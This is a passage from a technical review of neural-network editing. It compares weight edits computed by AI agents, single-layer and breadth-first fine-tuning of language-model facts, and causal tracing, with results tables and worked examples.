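L_moved is low if the edit also works on unseen pictures of the concept, and L_unchanged is low if predictions on other pictures stay the same. Training adjusts the whole network to lower this loss and then discards the simulated edits. In the example, this could lower the third bird's value on the second feature.

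These are some of the net scores with standard training and with Edit-Ready Training (ERT):

| Task | Astra, standard | Astra, ERT | Opus, standard | Opus, ERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Move a bird species, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fix a confusion in Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Fix errors on sketches, ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
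| Average of all nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

ERT helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. An older method that simulates gradient steps instead of direct edits averaged 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus, and the small difference between it and ERT could be due to chance. ERT did not reliably improve any of the three smaller editors.

The net score, like PAINT's equal weighting of two tasks, can mask considerable harm. When Opus fixed confusions in Entity-30, ERT raised the share of targeted errors corrected from 45% to 77%. But it also raised the share of other correct predictions that the edits made wrong from 1.4% to 3.2%, and the average loss of overall accuracy from 1.0 to 2.4 points. Opus's edits lowered average accuracy in every setting, including those where the only aim was to correct errors.

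### A comparison with fine-tuning in particle physics

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) compares direct edits with gradient fine-tuning on the same fault. The model, OmniLearned, classifies jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum should hardly matter, but it reduced the share of W-boson jets the model recognised, from 80% to 54%. The model had learned from two datasets with different detection limits, and it treated a neutral particle with very low momentum as a sign that the jet came from the other dataset.

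They tried three repairs. The first was low-rank fine-tuning with a loss designed for this fault. The second used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's features as a combination of a few directions from a large set. With these, they found three directions that responded to weak particles and removed each from one weight matrix. In the third, Opus edited the weights, with at most 50 queries to an evaluation tool.

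| Repair | Remaining response to weak particles | W jets recognised | Response to meaningful changes | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Three directions removed | 0.11 | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Opus's edit (median of three runs) | 0.05 | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Weak particles removed from the input | 0.01 | 79% | 1 | 0 |

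Opus's edit corrected the fault about as well as fine-tuning did and better preserved the model's response to meaningful changes in a jet. It also carried over better to a new task. When the researchers trained a new output layer to predict a jet's mass, one weak photon changed the prediction by 10.6 GeV in the original model, 5.0 after fine-tuning, and 1.1 after Opus's edit.

Part of this advantage may come from the information Opus received. It could look up the predictions a correctly repaired model should make, whereas fine-tuning used a hand-built loss. When Opus had only a description of the fault, its remaining error rose from 0.12 to 0.33. Fine-tuning on the same target predictions would have been a fairer comparison. The task also supplied 10,240 practice jets, so it provides little evidence about repairs from a handful of examples.

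Filtering out the weak particles before they reach the model worked best (last row of the table), so fixing a fault in a model does not always require new weights. Editing the weights is still useful to someone who cannot control the input, or who wants the correction to carry over to other tasks built on the same model.

### TowerBridge: turning an agent's edit into a formula

A computed edit can also help when a fault affects many inputs slightly. In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) studied CLIP's errors in finding the photograph that matches a caption. They had Astra edit 13 versions of CLIP, and in 12 of them Astra changed an output projection, the kind of matrix that ProLIP trains. They turned the most common edit into a formula that needs no language model.

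TowerBridge compares correct pairs of pictures and captions with the wrong pairs that CLIP finds most similar. It identifies directions along which the wrong pairs agree more than the correct ones, then weakens a quarter of all directions, those that most favour wrong pairs, in the projections of both encoders:

W ← (I − 0.10 UUᵀ)W.

The columns of U are the chosen directions. Because both projections shrink by 10%, these directions keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of their weight in the similarity score. Suppose a correct photograph gets 0.30 from other directions and 0.20 from the weakened ones, while a wrong photograph gets 0.25 and 0.26. The wrong photograph scores higher before the edit, 0.51 to 0.50, but the correct one scores higher afterwards, 0.462 to 0.461, ignoring a final rescaling. A second, smaller shrink then targets the wrong pairs that have become the closest competitors.

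Alomari and colleagues add up six retrieval scores, each a percentage. The TowerBridge formula raised this total by an average of 16.8 points on 21 versions of CLIP, or 2.8 points per score, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most half a point. On the 13 versions that Astra had edited, the formula raised the total by 18.2 points, compared with 12.2 for Astra's edits. The formula took seconds to compute, while Astra's sessions took between 3.6 and 12.1 hours.

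Gradient training can still do better than TowerBridge. On the validation data, TowerBridge gained 29.1 points with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, while a matrix trained for the same place in the network, on the same 5,000 pictures, gained 38.7. On two other versions of the model, the trained matrix led by at most 2.2 points. Low-rank fine-tuning of the OpenAI model gained 46.9 points on the test data. TowerBridge's main advantages are that it needs very little compute and no search for training settings.

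### When to compute an edit instead of training the layer

A computed edit is most useful when an engineer has very few examples and can specify what the layer should have produced. In the snow repair, the original photograph supplied that target. A few misclassified pictures and their labels don't supply one, so the edit has to rely on contrasts between those pictures and others, as in the final-layer edits. With a few hundred representative examples, training the layer and testing it on held-out pictures is safer.

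Prior knowledge can partly make up for missing examples. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave language models sixteen examples of a task and asked them to edit a weaker model. The finished edits matched fine-tuning, but they also drew on the editing models' prior knowledge of the task. When the editing models relied on the examples alone, only the strongest stayed close to fine-tuning. In a model with 7 billion weights, only six edits were completed. They averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for low-rank fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the method makes changes easier to read but not more accurate.

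Edits by language models also vary widely between attempts. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had Astra search three times for an edit that would improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics. All three edits changed the MLP down-projection of the same layer, but the gains were 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights and the worst changed more than a million. In six of the paper's 16 searches on various tasks, Astra found no edit reliable enough to keep. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which tightly restricts how often an agent may run the network, no agent came close to matching a gradient-based repair of a language model.

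Damage confined to one place is easier to repair. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) replaced eight rows of one MLP down-projection in a 27-billion-weight Qwen model with strong noise, which left it able to solve almost nothing. An undamaged copy of the model located the faulty matrix and wrote new values for it without reading the original ones. The repaired model recovered 83% of its original accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair.

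## Can fine-tuning one layer change what a language model knows?

Training a single matrix can teach a language model thousands of new facts. For several years researchers believed otherwise, because fine-tuning did badly in most comparisons of methods for changing what a model knows. Much of its poor performance came from the order in which those comparisons presented the facts.

### A factual edit and its tests

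Research on editing usually treats a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Dave Winfield, plays, baseball). An edit replaces o with a new object o′, so that the model completes a prompt about s and r with o′. Many test edits are deliberately false, because the model cannot already know a false answer. Suppose an engineer wants a model to answer that Winfield, a retired baseball player, played basketball. There are four common tests:

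| Test | Prompt for the edited model | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What sport does Dave Winfield play? (the training prompt) | basketball |
| Generalisation | Dave Winfield was a professional in which sport? | basketball |
| Locality | What sport does Babe Ruth play? | the same answer as before |
| General capability | school mathematics, translation and so on | the same accuracy as before |

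Most of the experiments below use two datasets. ZsRE contains questions with altered answers, and CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements. Unusually, CounterFact tests generalisation by putting unrelated text in front of the training prompt without changing the prompt's wording.

### FT-L, ROME and the reputation of fine-tuning

In 2020, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects of fine-tuning by limiting how far each weight could move:

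minimise L(θ) subject to |θ_j − θ0_j| ≤ ε for every weight j,

where L is the loss on the new facts. FT-L applies this idea to the MLP of one layer and freezes everything else. Researchers usually choose the layer by causal tracing, a way of estimating where a network recalls a fact.

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, computes the change to the matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It treats an MLP down-projection W as a memory of keys and values, like the layer in the repair of snowy roads:

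1. Run the prompt and record the vector k* that enters W at the last token of the subject. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector v* that leads the model to give the new answer.
3. Add the rank-one update that makes W return v* for k* and disturbs its output for other keys as little as possible.

MEMIT extends ROME to several neighbouring layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

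Fine-tuning seemed crude compared with these methods. Researchers found that it overfitted the model to the exact wording of the training prompt, damaged unrelated abilities and made the model lose earlier edits.

### Two orders of training

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this poor performance to the training loop. They found that the code used in earlier comparisons trained the model on one fact until it was learned, then moved on to the next and never returned, an order they call depth-first. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing over the whole training set several times, usually in small batches.

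A model with two weights shows why the order matters. Its output is w·x, and w starts at (0, 0). Fact A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and fact B requires 0 for (1, 1). Training on A until its output is correct gives w = (1, 0). Gradient descent on B then moves w along (1, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), which corrects the output for B but reduces the output for A to 0.5. Depth-first training stops there. If training instead keeps alternating between A and B, the output for A is 0.75 after the second pass and 0.875 after the third, and w approaches (1, −1), where both outputs are correct.

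Yang and colleagues tested both orders on 1,000 facts with FT-M, a relative of FT-L that trains on every token of the new answer. To isolate the effect of order, they updated the weights after each single fact in both cases. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B, in per cent:

| Measure | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, reliability | 75.3 | 99.7 |
| ZsRE, generalisation | 67.2 | 91.8 |
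| ZsRE, capability | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| CounterFact, reliability | 80.0 | 99.9 |
| CounterFact, generalisation | 52.6 | 75.1 |
| CounterFact, capability | 29.9 | 30.9 |

Changing the order had an even larger effect on AdaLoRA, a form of low-rank fine-tuning, raising its reliability on ZsRE from 3.8% to 90.5%.

To test directly for overwriting, they divided the 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups. After depth-first training on all five in turn, the model answered 96% of the last group correctly but only 51% of the first, with the other groups in between. After five breadth-first passes, it answered 97% to 99% of every group correctly.

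Breadth-first training alone did not protect the model's other abilities. Capability, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, translation and sentiment, was 57.3 before editing, far above the figures in the table. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to updating on one fact at a time, because gradients vary greatly from one fact to the next. Averaging over a batch of B facts reduces random variation by a factor of about √B, so a batch of 100 has about a tenth as much as a single fact. Larger batches raised FT-M's capability substantially but slightly reduced its generalisation.

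In practice, facts arrive over time, so there is no complete set to train on. Yang and colleagues suggest retraining on the whole collection each time a fact is added, or waiting until a batch has built up. In their later tests on LLaMA-3-8B, training took about 0.27 seconds per ZsRE fact. At that rate, a run over 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes, which is practical once a day but not after every correction.

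### Why FT-L still fails

FT-L still failed with breadth-first training. Its reliability was at most 0.6% on all three models and both datasets, whatever the training order. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training signal, which they say comes only from the last token of the answer. If the new answer is "ice hockey", this signal trains the model to write "hockey" after "ice" but not to begin with "ice".

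That cannot be the whole explanation. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) found in *KLOD* that only 40 of the 3,000 CounterFact answers they sampled had more than one token. For the rest, training on one token should have been enough. One possible cause is that Yang and colleagues added an end-of-text marker to every answer. If FT-L trained only on that marker, the model learned only when to stop writing.

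Jeong and colleagues describe FT-L differently, as training on the answer at the last position of the prompt. Their depth-first version had a reliability of 19.8% on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4% with LLaMA-3-8B. The name "FT-L" thus refers to different training procedures, and a low FT-L score is weak evidence that one layer cannot learn a fact.

### Almost any layer can store the fact

Earlier fine-tuning methods usually trained the same layer that ROME or a related method edits. Yang and colleagues instead tested every layer of three models, training in turn the whole layer, its attention part, its MLP, the MLP's up-projection alone, and the MLP's down-projection alone. Testing these five options in each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers took 160 runs, each on 1,000 ZsRE facts.

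Nearly every location gave almost perfect reliability, and the down-projection was the most consistent. Yu's team had similarly found that most single layers of LLaMA2-7B could improve a task when trained with ordinary gradients. The locations differed mainly in their other effects:

- Generalisation was best in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP gave better results than training one matrix.
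- Capability was best preserved by training only the up- or down-projection, especially in later layers.

Yang and colleagues prioritised capability because adding reworded prompts to the training data can improve generalisation later. They chose the down-projection of layer 22 in LLaMA-3-8B, all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B, and the down-projection of layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B. They generally recommend a down-projection in a later layer. Only the LLaMA choice fits that rule exactly, though they report that later layers also work well in Qwen. An engineer with a different model should therefore test several locations before relying on the rule.

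### LocFT-BF

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains the chosen matrix breadth-first in batches. In LLaMA-3-8B, this matrix has about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

Yang and colleagues compared it with specialised editors on 3,000 facts from each dataset. AlphaEdit belongs to the same family as ROME and restricts each update to directions that should not affect the knowledge to be preserved. RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes, and UltraEdit computes them with linear algebra. The models had to write their answers freely. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B, in per cent:

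| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalisation | ZsRE capability | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 68.3 | 31.2 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
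| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset (the third dataset is a collection of real facts from Wikipedia). It also had the best generalisation in six of the nine. Its weak point was generalisation on CounterFact, where MEMIT and AlphaEdit have an advantage because they train on prompts that start with random text. When Yang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF on the same kind of prompts, its generalisation score rose from 33.2% to 50.9% in LLaMA and from 11.8% to 44.9% in Qwen.

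Small differences in software had an equally large effect. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a standard fine-tuning library, LLaMA's generalisation on CounterFact rose from 33.2% to 71.5% without any extra prompts. They suggest the cause may be how the library averages the loss over tokens.

LlamaFactory also allowed a direct comparison with training all the weights. These are the results on ZsRE, in per cent:

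| Model | Weights trained | Reliability | Generalisation | Capability (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | one location | 95.1 | 79.1 | 56.0 (57.3) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | all | 98.5 | 87.6 | 40.4 (57.3) |
| Mistral-7B | one location | 95.0 | 71.4 | 41.4 (44.8) |
| Mistral-7B | all | 96.4 | 87.4 | 16.1 (44.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | one location | 98.8 | 75.7 | 60.8 (58.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all | 99.2 | 84.7 | 59.1 (58.5) |

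In every model, training all the weights taught the facts better than training one location. But training only one location better protected the model's other abilities, which made a large difference in LLaMA and Mistral and almost none in Qwen. Yang and colleagues' Qwen results on ZsRE do not support their claim that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical editing.

### 100,000 facts and 72 billion weights

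Reliability stayed nearly perfect when Yang and colleagues increased the number of ZsRE facts edited into a single matrix from 3,000 to 100,000 in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models also kept their general capability, although generalisation declined. Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit lost general capability sharply after 20,000 facts.

Searching every layer of a very large model would take too much compute, so the team tried two shortcuts for choosing which layer to fine-tune in larger Qwen2.5 models. One used layer 6, as in Qwen2.5-7B, and the other used the layer at the same relative depth. Layer 6 is the seventh of 28 layers because numbering starts at zero, so the matching layer in the 72-billion-weight model is the twentieth of 80. With 1,000 facts, both shortcuts gave a reliability of at least 98.6% at every size. Generalisation fell from 83.4% in the 7-billion-weight model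 to between 65% and 70% in the two largest.

Finally, they taught 100,000 facts to the 72-billion-parameter model. It gave the new answer 99.8% of the time when asked the training question (reliability), but 57.6% of the time when the question was changed (generalisation). Its capability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

### What other groups found in 2026

Jeong and colleagues repeated the LocFT-BF experiment with the original code and the same matrices, and confirmed the method's high reliability. After 3,000 edits, LLaMA-3-8B got 99.8% of the CounterFact answers and 99.9% of the ZsRE answers right. It also scored 99.8% on 500 CounterFact cases when they let it write freely.

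They also measured locality, which Yang and colleagues had replaced with the capability tests, and the results were much worse. On prompts unrelated to the edits, the edited model's predictions matched the original's only 51.2% of the time after ZsRE and 1.9% after CounterFact. The CounterFact figure was similarly low across three random seeds. The ZsRE edits did not change capability, so general tests can miss this kind of damage completely.

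After the CounterFact edits, however, Jeong and colleagues found that capability fell from 62.1 to 41.9. Yang and colleagues had reported almost no loss in the same model, from 57.3 to 57.1. Both groups used the same five kinds of test, and it is unclear why their results differ.

Jeong and colleagues trace much of the damage to the loss function. Ordinary training keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when the model already prefers it, and it doesn't control what happens to the alternatives. Their method, KLOD, trains the same matrix with a different loss. At each token of the answer, leaving out some averaging, it is

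max(0, log(τ/(1 − τ)) − log(p/(1 − p))) + 0.6·D_other + 1.2·D_prompt,

where p is the probability of the new answer. The first term becomes zero once p reaches the threshold τ, which they set to 0.85. D_other measures changes in the relative probabilities of the other possible tokens, and D_prompt measures changes in the model's predictions while it reads the prompt.

Suppose a model gives "baseball" 60%, "football" 20%, "golf" 10% and "basketball" 10% for Winfield. After an ideal KLOD edit, "basketball" would have 85%. The other three would share the remaining 15% in their old proportions, with "baseball" at 10%, "football" at 3.3% and "golf" at 1.7%.

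In LLaMA-3-8B, this raised locality from 1.9% to 44.8% on CounterFact and from 51.2% to 86.5% on ZsRE, with reliability still above 99%. It lowered CounterFact generalisation from 55.8% to 47.4%, but generalisation rose in Qwen2.5-7B. With the threshold but without the two preservation terms, locality on CounterFact was only 2.0%. Much of the harm therefore came from the training objective, and an engineer can reduce it without moving to another layer.

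Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results for LocFT-BF in *CrispEdit*, which presents their own specialised editor. In a test on 3,000 ZsRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B, LocFT-BF's reliability was 69.5% when the prompt included a question-answering context and 25.2% when it did not, compared with 80.5% and 57.4% for CrispEdit. Both methods largely preserved the model's general abilities.

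CrispEdit fine-tunes five down-projections but removes the part of each update that would most harm the model's general abilities. It estimates that a small change in the weights from θ0 to θ raises the loss on those abilities by about ½(θ − θ0)ᵀH(θ − θ0), where H is the curvature of the loss in different directions. A step of 0.1 raises this loss by 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.005 where the curvature is 1. CrispEdit therefore moves the weights only in the flatter directions.

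Ikram and colleagues also report that LocFT-BF did markedly worse with 10,000 facts, and they conclude that one layer lacks the capacity for so many. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used 100,000 facts. Jeong and colleagues used 150,000 ZsRE facts and found that KLOD, which trains one matrix, was still around 90% reliable and that LocFT-BF was comparable. The weak results in the CrispEdit comparison are more likely due to some difference in training or prompting than to a limit on what one matrix can hold.

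A sequential version of CrispEdit does challenge another part of Yang and colleagues' argument, because it shows that repeated passes are not the only way to prevent overwriting. It receives the facts in successive batches and does not return to old ones, but it protects the directions that earlier batches used. It reached 71.1% with context and 72.8% without.

Specialised editors may also keep an advantage in other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. With side effects held about equal, a version of MEMIT carried facts over to paraphrases much better than constrained fine-tuning did. Constrained fine-tuning is the older kind of baseline, so this result does not show how MEMIT would compare with LocFT-BF.

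*MuEdit* (2026), published in November, still uses the older baseline, fine-tuning for 30 epochs "per edit". This baseline can make a new editor look better than breadth-first training would.

### A harder test with legal facts

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for one-layer training. The goal was to teach models facts that appear inside long, formulaic documents. The first of three datasets has 1,176 yes-or-no questions about housing law in different US states. The second contains real statutes with altered numbers, such as a notice period of 37 days, and the third contains real legal values that the original model got wrong.

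Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight in the loss. In the housing data, legal citations make up 81.4% of the trained tokens and the actual answers only 5.1%, so training mostly teaches the model to write citations. Heimann and Jacob's main remedy is to give each type of token an equal share:

L = (1/K) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_{t∈c} L_t,

where K is the number of types, n_c is the number of tokens of type c and L_t is the loss on token t. With three types (answers, citations and other text), the answers' share rises from 5.1% to 33.3%.

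The score on the housing data is how often a model gave a higher probability of "yes" to a state where the answer was yes than to one where it was no. Guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.560 before training, 0.652 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.760 with balanced types.

They also tried a version of FT-L that trained only the down-projection of one layer, without FT-L's limit on how far each weight could move. They tested six layers and three learning rates on the housing data, then used the best combination, layer 8 with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, on all three datasets. One-layer training did better than the untrained model on every dataset, but worse than ordinary fine-tuning and much worse than the balanced method.

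Weight interpolation did not help the model learn either. No mixture of the original weights and those from ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on the trained housing questions than the fine-tuned weights alone. Mixing preserved more of the model's existing knowledge of citations, but the model learned less.

### Task, data or implementation?

The training order cannot explain why one layer did so well for Yang and colleagues and less well here, because both studies passed repeatedly over all the facts. But they differed in several other ways:

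| | Yang and colleagues | Heimann and Jacob |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights | a full matrix or layer | a low-rank correction to one matrix |
| Location | chosen for each model | layer 8 for all three datasets |
| Passes over the data | 25, according to Jeong and colleagues | 3 in the general set-up |
| Text in the loss | the new answer | the answer and the text around it |
| Main test | the model writes the answer | the model ranks possible answers |

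The task may explain part of the gap. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research studies simple triples, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of learning. A yes-or-no answer that depends on both the state and the legal question may be harder to store than one fact about one person. Specialist subject matter alone does not explain the difference, because LocFT-BF learned 930 medical facts with about 98% reliability in all three of Yang and colleagues' models, although that test included no paraphrases.

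Surrounding text makes the facts harder to learn. When Heimann and Jacob removed the citations and other text from the loss but still trained throughout the network, Qwen's score on the housing data rose from 0.652 to 0.768. But surrounding text also hinders ordinary fine-tuning, so it explains the gap only if it hinders single-layer fine-tuning more. It might, since one matrix then has to learn long citations as well as answers, but nobody has tested this.

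The short training probably matters too. In the data with altered numbers, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the new value above the old one in 90.9% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, but wrote the new value in only 4.7% of its own continuations. Even training throughout the network did not teach the facts as well as in Yang and colleagues' test, where models wrote nearly every new answer. With so few passes, how much a method learns per step matters more, which puts a low-rank correction to one matrix at a disadvantage.

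The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, training all the weights taught ZsRE facts better than training one location. Training one location did less damage to the model's other abilities, but Heimann and Jacob's comparison with one-layer training measured only how much the model had learned.

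## What do single-layer changes show about how a model is organised?

Changing a behaviour by changing one layer does not show that the model stores the behaviour in that layer. In Yang and colleagues' sweep, almost every layer of a language model could learn the same thousand new facts, but the old versions of those facts are very unlikely to have been stored separately in every layer.

The tempting conclusion mixes up four claims, each of which needs a different experiment:

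| Claim about a layer | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| Changing it is sufficient for the correction | Change this layer alone and measure the behaviour |
| Changing it is necessary | Let every other layer change and see whether the correction fails |
| It is the best place for the correction | Make the same correction in each layer and compare success and side effects |
| It holds the original behaviour | Remove or restore the layer's contribution in the uncorrected model |

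A toy model with one weight in each of two layers shows how the claims can come apart. Let x and y be the changes to the two weights, and let the improvement on some task be

x + y − ½x² − ½y² − 0.8xy.

Training either layer alone moves its weight by 1 and gives an improvement of 0.5. Training both moves each weight by 0.556 and gives an improvement of 0.556. Training one layer therefore achieves 90% of the joint improvement, so each layer is nearly sufficient and neither is necessary. Copying only the first layer's change from the jointly trained model gives an improvement of 0.40. Combining the two separately trained changes gives only 0.2, because together they overshoot.

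The term 0.8xy makes the layers partial substitutes. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, call this kind of interaction coupling. They split the curvature of the loss into a part D within layers and a part E between layers, and define

ρ = ‖D^(−1/2) E D^(−1/2)‖,

which is 0.8 in the toy model. For a quadratic loss with ρ below 1, they prove that the best joint change differs from the best separate changes by at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times a factor that depends on the gradient and the curvature within layers. That multiplier is 0.11 at ρ = 0.1 and 4 at ρ = 0.8. Experiments on single layers therefore add up to an account of the whole model only when coupling is weak.

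### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing looks for a fact in the original model without changing any weights. The developers of ROME used it to decide which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and save the output of every layer at every token. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
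2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but replace the output at one token and one layer with the saved version. The later layers continue from there.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns.
5. Repeat this for every token and layer.

The result of each restoration is

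tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy),

so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If one restoration brought "Seattle" back to 0.60, its effect would be 0.65.

In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, which produces larger effects. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five layers at a time and kept the highest effect over all tokens, which gave one number per layer. The number of layers restored together, called the window size, partly determines where a fact seems to be located. With a window of ten, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring ten layers, but the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only the first five. When Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the largest effects moved towards the two ends of the network.

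Tracing also measures the information in a layer's output, which may not be stored in that layer's weights. For example, an MLP in layer 15 may produce an output that points to Seattle because layer 5 has already retrieved the city and passed it on.

### Editing 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J answered correctly. GPT-J is a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. ROME and MEMIT successfully edit it in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

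They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying layers from the first to the last. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The correlation between the strength of a fact's causal trace at a layer and the rewrite score from editing that layer was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, the correlation should be positive.

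A regression over all the tested layers led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer for ROME to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

### Most of the layer effect comes from the last layer

The exact choice of layer matters less than the figure of 94.7% suggests. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except layer 28, the last one. The regression's R² and average error imply that the scores had a total variance of about 0.10. The other layers' averages, all between 0.96 and 1, can have a variance of at most 0.02², or 0.0004, which is 0.4% of that total. Nearly all of the layer effect must therefore come from layer 28, where the same figures imply an average score close to zero. Hase and colleagues do not report a regression without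 that layer.

The edit probably fails at layer 28 because that is the model's last layer. ROME computes the edit at the last token of the subject, but the model produces the answer at the end of the prompt, so attention in later layers has to carry the new information from one position to the other.

The high scores elsewhere also weaken the comparison with tracing. When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for anything to predict. Other measures and methods leave more room, and tracing still adds little:

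| Edit and measure | R², layer only | R², tracing only | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original prompt | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, paraphrased prompts | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, original prompt | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| ROME, erasing the true answer | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fine-tuning five layers, forcing the true answer despite noise | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

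The fourth row, on erasing facts, matters most for claims about where facts are stored. Tracing didn't help there, even though knowing where a fact is would seem especially useful for erasing it. The edit in the last row resembles causal tracing as closely as an edit can, because it also adds noise to the subject and tries to restore the true answer. Even there, tracing explained only another 3.2% of the variance, the largest gain in any of the comparisons of rewrite scores.

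Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, in case facts are generally so spread out that every edit reaches part of them. For ROME, including the tracing results raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. They found similar results with a second dataset, with the older model GPT2-XL, and with another way of locating facts, which sets a layer's outputs to zero.

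### Overriding a fact without removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without replacing it where it is stored. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the layers' outputs add up, a change in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. Suppose layers 15 to 20 together add 3 points to the score for "Paris", and "Rome" has none. An edit in layer 6 that leads the model to add 5 points to "Rome" changes the answer, even if all 3 points for "Paris" remain.

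They also point out a difficulty with this explanation, which they leave unresolved. Swapping a transformer's layers does serious damage, so later layers must depend on receiving particular information at particular points. It is therefore surprising that a new fact can be added at almost any layer.

Tracing can still help to choose the token position and the kind of component to edit, even if it does not help to choose the layer for an individual fact. It drew attention to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others. The evidence covers only short factual statements and models of up to 6 billion weights, and other abilities may be harder to override.

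The successful ROME edits therefore show that editing any one of many layers can change a fact, but not that any of those layers is necessary or held the old fact. Similarly, when researchers locate a behaviour and then edit there to confirm the location, a successful edit is weak evidence unless they also try the edit elsewhere.

### What a factual edit changes inside the model

A more recent method uses edits to find the internal features connected with a fact. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and compared the model's computation before and after. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with a large set of features, only some of which are active on any input. Software then builds a graph from these features, estimating how much each one contributes to the answer.

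One edit changed layers 3 to 10 so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. New features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the subject, where MEMIT writes, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. Most of the features that vanished were in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model had previously been computing the answer "Paris". The edit thus removed the old answer's features from layers whose weights it had not changed. This fits the idea that new information early in the network redirects later processing, but it doesn't show whether the early weights still contain the old fact.

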